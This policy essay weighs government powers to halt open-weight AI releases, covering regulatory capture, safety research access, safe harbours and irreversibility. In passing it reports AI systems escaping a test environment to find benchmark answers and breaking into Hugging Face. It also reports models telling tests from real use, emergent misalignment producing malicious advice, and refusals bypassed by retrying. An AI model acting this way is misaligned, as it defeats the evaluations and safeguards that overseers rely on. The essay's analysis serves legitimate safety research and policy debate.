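Critics explain the closed companies' support for some rules as regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms shape regulation to suit themselves. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that critics including David Sacks say greater scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture because it might entrench the largest companies. Sacks had also warned in June against restricting access to America's most advanced models, which are closed, so he was not defending only open developers.

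Lambert makes a more specific accusation against Anthropic, which has published accounts of Chinese companies training their models on Claude's answers and has written to members of Congress about it. He accepts that the campaign may have begun with a genuine business concern but calls it "the definition of regulatory capture", because Anthropic would gain substantially if the government banned its Chinese competitors' models. He also finds the company's position inconsistent, arguing that if its models are so powerful that the government should ban open equivalents, Anthropic should be able to protect its own service from copying.

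The motive is plausible, and some people at closed companies are openly hostile to open models. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism", according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). OpenAI's official position was milder. A spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese open models "are not an argument against openness", but wanted a national framework for evaluating new models. The company did not explain how open models would fit into that framework.

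But a financial motive does not make a safety argument wrong, and the companies have not behaved as the capture theory predicts. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047. In the same letter where it described the bill as a gift to big tech, Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that "nearly every major developer" had concerns about it. Both could be true, since a large company might dislike a rule that costs it money even if the rule hurts its smaller rivals more. Still, companies that expected to gain much from the bill would hardly have campaigned against it.

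Anthropic's draft federal bill fits the theory even less well. According to Hashim, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and the court would not defer to the department's judgement. The judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. These limits would protect open developers as well as Anthropic, and a company that wanted the government to remove its open competitors would not normally propose them.

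The draft could still favour large companies in other ways. Outside evaluators would certify themselves, and a rich developer could afford a long court case more easily than a start-up could. Hashim believes self-interest explains the draft. That may well be right, but the aim would then be to escape a halt power rather than to use one against rivals. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language overriding state law had not been precise enough and would change.

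Closed companies also disagree with each other about regulation. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a version of a frontier safety bill that required independent tests every six months and let the attorney general sue. Weeks later OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions, according to Axios. If the two companies were working together to exclude competitors, they would presumably have endorsed the same version.

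Open developers can pursue their own interests through regulation too. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) criticises "open-source exceptionalism", the belief that openness should excuse a developer from rules that bind others. Atkinson was a lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes open models, until January 2025. He denies that open models have disrupted the oligopoly in AI and argues that they can reinforce existing power. He notes that Google, Meta and Alibaba all describe some of their work as open, although he classes them as mostly closed. An exemption for anyone who publishes weights would therefore help some of the largest companies. Atkinson would limit special treatment to genuine non-commercial research that met strict conditions.

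His article is mostly about copyright, privacy and similar laws, so it does not settle who should be subject to a halt. It also appeared before open models accounted for most of the traffic on OpenRouter and Vercel. A study that Björkegren cites found that open and closed models' shares of one marketplace shifted with their relative prices and abilities, which suggests that they compete. But Atkinson is right that publishing weights does not by itself spread power widely, since large companies such as Amazon and Nvidia now publish some of the best American open models.

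### Computing power as a rival explanation

The cost of computing power explains much of the concentration that critics fear from halts. A training run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $140 million at rental prices, with or without a licence. Serving customers takes more computing power. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Krywko. Publishing the weights helped Moonshot get around the shortage by letting companies with spare chips run the model, but Moonshot still had to find the chips to train it first.

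Users of AI report the same problem. In a survey of 1,411 developers conducted for Mozilla, 27 per cent named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge in using open models, the most common answer. Security, privacy or compliance concerns came next, at 26 per cent. That category is too broad to show how many developers worried about regulation, and the survey had no question about halts. The results do suggest that a government could do a good deal to reduce concentration by paying for computing power, as California planned to do with CalCompute.

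The amount of capital involved strengthens the point. In one week of November, Anthropic raised more than three times Andreessen Horowitz's entire committed capital in 2024. A start-up that cannot match that will struggle to build a frontier model under any rules. But Lambert observed in July that the number of organisations able to build leading models had not yet fallen as costs rose, which is a reason not to treat concentration as inevitable.

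### Models that stay inside the company

A developer barred from releasing a model can still use it to write code, design experiments and train a successor, while competitors and the public must use older models. The June order worked partly this way, because Anthropic's American employees could lawfully have gone on using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

By late 2026 the leading companies were keeping powerful models to themselves without being ordered to. On 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely, and that some were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that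 Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

These models are useful while they remain private. The results on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published on 30 November came from an internal model that outside cryptographers could not use. Private models also make the gap between open and closed AI look smaller than it is. Raschka compares open models only with publicly available closed ones, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a government or a company delays a closed release, open models seem to catch up even though the developer's real lead has not changed.

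The premise about internal use is therefore correct, and it is the strongest part of the concentration argument, but it counts only against rules that cover release alone. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, as reported, would require approval before release and could leave a company free to exploit a refused model internally. The FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills would let officials restrict internal use as well. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that as an experiment it will now wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. That delay is short compared with the months a company may then have the model to itself.

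If a halt extended to internal use, officials would need inspectors inside the company to know whether it was obeying. The halt would then restrict research as well as sales, which would raise the academic-freedom objections again if the same rule were applied to universities.

An open developer would lose more than a closed one from a ban on release, even if both could keep using their models internally. The open developer's model would in effect become closed. If officials allowed it to sell access through an app, it would need enough chips to serve every customer itself, which Moonshot did not have in July. An American start-up in the same position could not meet the demand or let other companies meet it, so its customers would probably go to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

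## The claim that halts would weaken independent safety research

Open-weights advocates argue that halting open releases could make AI less safe, because outside researchers would lose access to new models to study. Many safety experiments require a model's weights, and outsiders can usually get those only if the developer publishes them. If a government stopped new open releases, researchers would have to keep using older models, whose faults may differ from those of the systems people use. The argument assumes that companies with closed models will not give outsiders enough access to make up for the loss.

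Howard made the broadest version of the claim in 2024, writing that open source was the basis of "nearly all academic research (including safety and security research)". This version is easier to believe because it includes open-source software as well as models, but that also makes it less relevant to a halt. If a new model were stopped, researchers would still have software libraries and any weights they had already downloaded.

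### What each kind of research needs

Researchers who test behaviour give a model questions or tasks and judge what it does. They need only an interface, so they can study closed models as easily as open ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), for example, reports a median violation rate on its safety test of 23.7 per cent for 26 proprietary models and 72.8 per cent for 46 open-weight ones. Access to weights helps this kind of work mainly by making results easier to check later, since outsiders can't repeat an experiment on a closed model after the company retires it.

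Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings, such as which parts become active when it gives a deceptive answer. An ordinary interface returns the answer but not this activity.

Researchers run retraining experiments to see how changes to a model's training affect its behaviour. Some companies sell fine-tuning through their interfaces but reveal little or nothing about the process. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from the Georgetown centre CSET, says this limits the scientific value of most work done with these services.

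Tests of safeguards built into a model's weights depend most on full access. Researchers have to modify the model and see whether the safeguard still works, and a company's service allows only the modifications the company chooses to offer.

| Kind of research | With an ordinary interface | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | Possible until the company changes or retires the model | Possible, and repeatable years later |
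| Interpretability | Mostly impossible | Possible |
| Retraining experiments | Possible for some models, using the company's methods | Possible with any method |
| Tests of built-in safeguards | Very limited | Possible |

Miller and colleagues identified eight ways researchers use language models. Five require the weights, two (fine-tuning and examining a model's internals) mostly do, and one, prompting, does not. Among highly cited papers that named one of eight open model families, the team found 258 from 2019 to 2024 that needed weights (242 without duplicates). About 67 per cent of these fine-tuned a model and 27 per cent examined its internals. In a sample of 137 papers that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing but prompt them.

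This is good evidence that weights allow a wider range of experiments. It does not show what share of safety research depends on them, because the team selected papers that used open models, from every field. No known study has counted safety papers separately, so Howard's "nearly all" is a guess. Much of any lost research would probably have come from universities, since nearly 90 per cent of the papers that needed weights had an academic author, although academics are also more likely than companies to publish.

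Developers of open models make similar points about access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that some interpretability and alignment research needs direct access to a model's weights. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework, has an interest in that conclusion because it publishes open models. But the framework acknowledges that the weights alone are not enough to reproduce a model's training, which also requires the original data and code.

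### Studies that used open models

The best-known recent example depended less on open weights than its reputation suggests. *Emergent Misalignment*, published by Jan Betley and colleagues in February 2025, showed that narrow training can produce broad bad behaviour. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the model did not disclose to the user. When they asked it selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. GPT-4o is a closed model, and the team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They also found the effect in open models, notably a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, but it was weaker.

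Open weights mattered more when researchers tried to explain the result. Later in 2025, another group reproduced it in models with as few as half a billion weights, small enough for a student to study on a single chip. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activity before and after narrow training. They found that the activity produced by the test questions alone, before training, could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. Training also shifted internal activity in similar ways on the training examples and the test questions. Users of GPT-4o cannot see the model's internal activity, but OpenAI's researchers can, and they published a study of the same effect inside GPT-4o in June 2025.

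*Deep Ignorance*, also from 2025, tested a safeguard that developers apply before training. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data and then trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing harmful examples can be ten times more effective at preventing harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may also reduce useful abilities. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training but discarded many harmless documents.

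The team needed data, code and a modest amount of computing power for that experiment. Nobody could have done it with another developer's finished model, open or closed. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model of 6.9 billion weights trained on roughly 550 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10^22 operations. That is less than a four-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold in American laws and bills. At the prices used earlier for a run at the threshold, one such model would cost about $32,000. A halt on frontier releases would not have affected the study.

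The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 is better evidence for the advocates. R1 has 671 billion weights and performed nearly as well as the best closed models of its time. Casper and colleagues credit it with enabling independent safety research on near-frontier models. One of their two examples is the work of Goodfire, an interpretability start-up that trained tools on R1 to pick out recognisable concepts in its internal activity. Outsiders could not have done this with a closed reasoning model, however much they paid for access.

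The other example, by Zhou and colleagues, compared R1's safety with that of OpenAI's o3-mini. R1 did worse, and its written reasoning raised more safety concerns than its final answers. Researchers could see that reasoning because DeepSeek showed it in full, while OpenAI gave users only a summary of o3-mini's. However, DeepSeek's app also displayed the reasoning, so the study depended more on the company's willingness to show it than on access to the weights.

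### What a halt on new releases would take away

The usefulness of past open models does not show that halting new ones would do much harm. Most of the research that Miller and colleagues examined used models with 7 to 70 billion weights, far smaller than the leading systems. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, accounted for 49 of the 258 papers. Llama 3 is among the newest and most heavily trained of the eight families. Training its 70-billion-weight version on about 15 trillion tokens took roughly 6 × 10^24 operations, about a sixteenth of the 10^26 threshold. A halt power that applied only above that threshold would not have affected this research.

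R1 was below the threshold too, at roughly 3 × 10^24 operations for the base model. But it was close enough to the frontier to worry governments, so a halt power based on capability might have stopped it. The risk to safety research therefore depends heavily on how legislators define the models that officials can halt. The rules that would best catch a dangerous model trained cheaply would also catch the open models most valuable to safety researchers.

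The effect on research also depends on how long a halt lasts. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and it published larger versions in stages until November. Researchers used the model for years after this voluntary nine-month delay. A permanent ban on its release would have hindered their work far more. A frontier model that few academics can run today may be cheap to study in five years, but only if its developer eventually publishes it.

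Whether findings from small models hold for large ones depends on the question. Emergent misalignment appears in both tiny open models and GPT-4o, so researchers can study its causes with little compute and then check the results on larger models. The evidence on data filtering is less reassuring. A team led by OpenAI's Eric Wallace found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, an OpenAI open-weight model with up to about 120 billion weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that differences in method may explain why this result conflicts with *Deep Ignorance*. They also say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering.

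Some problems exist only in capable models. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish safety tests from real use, which can hide dangerous abilities from testers. Researchers can learn little about this behavior from a model too weak to notice that it is being tested, or about long autonomous tasks from a model too weak to carry them out. Such research depends heavily on access to models close to the frontier.

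Open models already lag the best closed ones by a few months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that in August the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months. If a government permanently capped what open models could do, independent researchers would soon be studying systems that hardly anyone still used. An American ban would not stop Chinese developers from publishing newer models, although it might stop American universities from using them.

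Even without a ban, many researchers cannot use the largest open models. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes making a model available from giving people the practical means to use it, such as computing infrastructure. At two bytes per weight, a 7-billion-weight model takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on one good chip. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion weights and takes up 1,100 gigabytes. Loading it would require 14 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and fully retraining it would require several times as many. A well-equipped university group could run some experiments on it, but a student with one chip could not.

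Publication also does not ensure that anyone tests a model properly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that researchers can study open models more easily, and *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the 2024 Columbia Convening in San Francisco, treats openness as a benefit to safety. Both claims are plausible, but Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, found that only one of 37 recent open-weight model families met all four of the evaluation standards they propose. Outsiders can fill some of the gaps, but they have to choose which of the many models to test.

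### The call for a safe harbour

Outsiders who study closed models risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. Companies' terms of service often prohibit techniques safety researchers use, such as provoking harmful answers or collecting large numbers of responses automatically. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour for independent evaluation, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group in Washington.

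*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), published the same month, proposed two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow established practice for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to close their accounts. The paper argued that companies should not be the only judges of good faith, because researchers have little protection if a company embarrassed by their findings can decide afterwards that they broke the rules.

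*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, examined seven leading developers. It found that none offered independent researchers comprehensive protection, according to a summary by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. OpenAI, Google and Meta paid people who reported security flaws, and some companies protected security researchers from legal action. But the paper reported that these policies did not cover research on safety and trustworthiness, and that Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. Someone who found a way to steal user data might therefore have had more protection than someone who found that a chatbot encouraged self-harm.

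In July 2023, AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that few had done so. In March 2025, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* still asked providers to refrain from legal action against a researcher unless they had evidence that the researcher had broken their rules.

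In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that organises security testing, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. Adoption is voluntary, and HackerOne benefits commercially if more companies invite testing. It is unclear whether any leading AI developer has adopted the framework. Security researchers have had stronger reassurance since about 2022, when the Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute them under the main computer-crime law for good-faith work, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

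The slow progress supports the case for open weights. Researchers who run a downloaded model have no account for its developer to suspend, and the developer may never know about the research. A restrictive licence can still cause them legal trouble, but it cannot interrupt an experiment. However, a legislature could give researchers who use closed models much of the same protection by requiring the companies it regulates to offer safe harbours, without any weights being published.

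### Access by invitation

A safe harbour protects people who use an ordinary interface. Structured access can give outsiders much more access than that interface does, by letting them study a closed model under conditions agreed with the company, without receiving a copy. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), the company says outside testers examined both early versions and the final candidates of its o3 model before release.

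In early 2026 several developers gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company and then a public one, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but the companies approved which private information METR could disclose.

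Published weights cannot replace this sort of access. Researchers cannot learn from a downloaded model how its developer monitors AI agents or what happened during a training run. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, investigators needed evidence from inside the company. OpenAI brought in METR, which published a detailed report on the incident in late August. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, after Anthropic announced a similar programme.

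### The dismissals at OpenAI

Within weeks of that promise, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company. Mikita Balesni had also worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October.

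OpenAI said the three researchers had handled sensitive information outside company procedures and had broken the trust their work required. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not disclose the specific violations or connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a public statement on 9 October, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

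The researchers gave a different account in a letter dated 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three denied leaking to a news site concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

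Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. An employee can break a reasonable confidentiality rule while doing valuable safety work, and a company can use such a rule to get rid of a critic. OpenAI has not published evidence for its version, and the researchers' version relies largely on private conversations.

More broadly, the letter complained that the dismissals were "chilling the open culture" at OpenAI. Outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them what to look for, so this would harm them whatever the reason for the dismissals. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR or to limit what auditors could see.

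### Assessors inside the company

OpenAI continued its work with METR. On 16 November, it announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert human control.

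The access is narrower than Altman had promised. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its terms were not comparable to "employee-level" access. Transluce has six weeks, starting in December, to examine a handful of models and a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and can request the removal of confidential information from its report. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company, which outsiders have no other way to learn about.

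The agreement contains some protections. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and equipment, and it keeps editorial control. It will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. Its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research has similar rights, and OpenAI cannot demand that it redact a finding just because the finding is unfavourable.

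Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to OpenAI's employees. None can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. After the October dismissals, few employees would find that reassuring. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

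Goodfire's role is the most relevant to the argument about weights, because its staff will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Outsiders can therefore do interpretability research on a closed model if the company invites them. But Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme as a whole but thought Goodfire's arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

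Structured access could replace downloadable weights for more research than it does now. Miller and colleagues note that companies could build interfaces that gave researchers far more control over closed models, but hold back to protect their intellectual property and revenue. Wider access would also create more opportunities for theft. But even a generous programme would have room for only a limited number of people, and the company would choose them. Researchers often make important discoveries by trying ideas that nobody would have approved. A doctoral student can download an open model and start testing an unusual hypothesis immediately, but would struggle to get a place in a research programme at OpenAI.

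A government can halt a model's release without ending outside study of it. Since the July text of the FRONTIER Act does not treat evaluation as deployment, a developer could let a university test a model that it could not legally release, unless the order also suspended internal work. The bill does not appear to require developers to give this access, so universities would depend on their goodwill. Legislators could allow long halts only if qualified outsiders get access to the model and may publish their findings. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests another compromise, in which only verified users could obtain the weights of some advanced models for approved purposes. Researchers could then retrain a halted model and examine its internals, although each additional copy would increase the risk of a leak.

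## The argument that published weights cannot be withdrawn

The best argument for letting governments halt open-weight models is that nobody can undo their publication. Officials who wrongly delay a model can allow its release later, but they cannot correct the mistake of allowing a dangerous one. Supporters of halt powers conclude that any check has to come before the weights go online. Open-weights advocates mostly accept that publication is irreversible but reply that defenders need the same models as attackers, and that a halt in one country achieves little if a developer elsewhere publishes an equally capable model.

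### Why the check would have to come first

A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards that fail and, as a last resort, switch the model off. It permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Anyone with the weights can often remove the model's trained refusals, though some attackers would not need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusal by retrying a few times.

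Taking down the official copy of a model's weights does little once others have them. In 2024, the US telecommunications agency, NTIA, cited Mixtral 8x7B as an example. The French company Mistral released that model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. California's legislators faced the same problem when they limited SB 1047's shutdown clause to copies the developer controls.

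Problems can also come to light after publication. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, recalled that the model drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers. Moonshot could train its next version differently but could not correct the copies people had already downloaded.

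The size of the newest models slightly weakens the argument. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Loading it would take 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so most users will rent space in a commercial data centre, which a government can regulate. NTIA noted that this makes legal measures such as takedown requests more useful against large models than small ones. But at $2 per chip-hour, 20 chips cost $40 an hour. A criminal gang could afford that, and could look for a data centre in a country with lax oversight.

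Closed models are not secure either. Lambert pointed out that people on the chat service Discord gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos while it was still in a very small trial. He added that users continue to jailbreak hosted models, and he thinks the contrast between insecure open weights and safe interfaces has been "very overblown". He is right that hosting often fails to prevent misuse. But a company that discovers a break-in can fix the flaw for every later user, which a developer of open weights cannot do.

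### Amodei's case for testing without a ban

In late July 2026, after reports that US officials might stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, some people accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. Dario Amodei replied in a statement on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weights models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

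Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. He considers open weights irrelevant to this danger, since the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese laboratory trained in secret and gave only to the army. He also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may increase these risks, because developers can hardly guard or monitor them and cannot withdraw them. But he argues that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not help, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

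He also asked for tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. He thought the answers to whether open models are more dangerous, and whether developers can reduce the danger, should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

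The statement leaves out what would happen to a model that failed. If testing were mandatory and the government could also block dangerous releases, as Amodei had requested in June, the most capable models would in effect need approval before release. A closed company might fix a failing model with a filter, but an open developer would have to change the model itself. Amodei mentions modular training, researched by Anthropic and the company AE Studio, as one promising method. Until such a method works reliably, applying the same tests to both would probably stop more open models than closed ones.

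Amodei's proposals would also benefit Anthropic commercially. He acknowledged that a ban would shield American companies from competition but denied that this was his goal. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, however, would slow the same Chinese competitors. This benefit does not refute his safety argument, and AISI, a government body with no models to sell, makes a similar one.

A more serious difficulty is that the testing would have to be global to work, as Amodei himself wrote. Even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks this might be possible for biological weapons, since preventing their spread is in China's interest too. Without a global agreement, American officials could test an American company's open model before release, but a Chinese company could publish an equally capable one without asking them.

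### The debate over Chinese models after Kimi K3

Kimi K3 made this difficulty an immediate political problem. Axios reported in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, and cost roughly 40 per cent less. David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told Axios that the danger was "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". On this view, the United States should respond to a strong Chinese model by making it easier for its own companies to compete.

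Others wanted restrictions. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* attributes the alarm among national-security officials to a combination of sophisticated coding, open weights, low prices and a lack of guardrails. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips to run open-source models, dismissed such concerns and told Axios that people should use excellent ones. A rival article on the same site, *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, proposed requiring any model, Chinese or American, to pass tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control before entering the US market.

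On 12 July, four days before Kimi K3 appeared, Lambert made the main argument against a ban. If the United States bans a model that remains legal in China, a criminal can still download it easily, while American companies and researchers obey the law and go without it. Lambert added that a ban would destroy the American businesses that host and adapt open models. Amodei, whom Lambert accuses of regulatory capture, reached the same conclusion about misuse two weeks later.

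This argument is persuasive against a ban on use. A ban might make a Chinese model slightly harder to obtain, because American hosting companies would stop offering it and criminals would have to rent chips and install it themselves. That would deter some careless amateurs, but probably not the groups that worry governments most. Requiring tests for market access has the same limitation, since a developer that failed them could publish the weights anyway. But it would restrict lawful users much less, because they could keep using the models that passed.

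A ban could also serve purposes largely unrelated to attacks, such as punishing Moonshot, which the White House accused in July of using banned Nvidia chips. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) criticizes Washington and Beijing for focusing on who may have AI models instead of what the models do, and advises Britain not to copy any American restrictions.

Lambert believes that only a global agreement could cap open models, and that governments are not close to one. China may be less permissive than his view suggests. In mid-October it proposed banning exports of technology for generating malicious software with AI and limiting exports of tools that find vulnerabilities automatically, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. If China applied such controls to model weights, an American halt would be much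 harder to evade. Moonshot nevertheless published the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November, according to Raschka's comparison of open models.

### Marginal risk and the NTIA report

Whether a halt is worthwhile depends largely on the model's marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, sets out a framework for assessing this risk. In a comment to the US government that year, Bommasani and colleagues proposed measuring it against closed models or older technologies such as search engines. Meta and Microsoft, which both had a commercial interest in open models, urged officials to adopt the idea. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which had no such interest, also recommended it.

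NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), which drew on 332 public comments, turned the idea into a test with three conditions. The risk must be greater when a model's weights are public than when they are private. It must also be greater than the risk from smaller models and non-AI tools. And it must come from future releases, beyond the risk from weights people can already download. The risk from a model that repeats textbook instructions fails the second condition, and the risk from one that writes the same attack code as last year's open models fails the third.

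Any developer can easily misuse the test by pointing to somebody else's model. NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 added that small increases in risk add up. If each new open model were 10 per cent more dangerous than the last, ten releases would multiply the danger by 2.6, although no single release would look alarming. A regulator could guard against this by comparing each model with a fixed starting point as well as with its latest rival.

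NTIA concluded in July 2024 that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act, if necessary by restricting access to models. The monitoring would include measuring how long open models took to match the abilities of leading closed ones.

That lag matters because it partly offsets a weakness that NTIA admitted in its own method. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify stopping a release may arrive only after it. Closed models usually acquire a dangerous ability first, so officials can test them to estimate what downloadable models will be able to do some months later.

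### What a six-month halt would buy

Suppose a government halts an open model that is good at exploiting software flaws, and a developer beyond its reach will publish an equally capable model in six months. The halt then delays attackers by at most six months, however long it formally lasts. The delay is shorter if somebody steals the weights or if attackers can get the same help from a closed model.

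Open models trail closed ones by about six months on some measures. CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. But a second open model can arrive much sooner. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which is better at hacking than GLM-5.2, about six weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.2. A halt that stopped only Z.ai would have delayed the release of open weights with at least GLM-5.2's hacking ability by about six weeks.

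The value of the time depends heavily on how defenders use it. Assume that the model does damage in proportion to the number of exploitable flaws that remain, and that defenders repair a share r of the remaining flaws every month. A halt of T months avoids the damage from the earliest months, when the most systems are exposed. As a share of all the damage the model would ever have done, the halt prevents

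1 − (1 − r)^T

The table applies this formula to three repair rates.

| Flaws repaired each month | Equal model after 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% of damage prevented | 6% | 11% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 47% |
| 25% | 25% | 58% | 82% |

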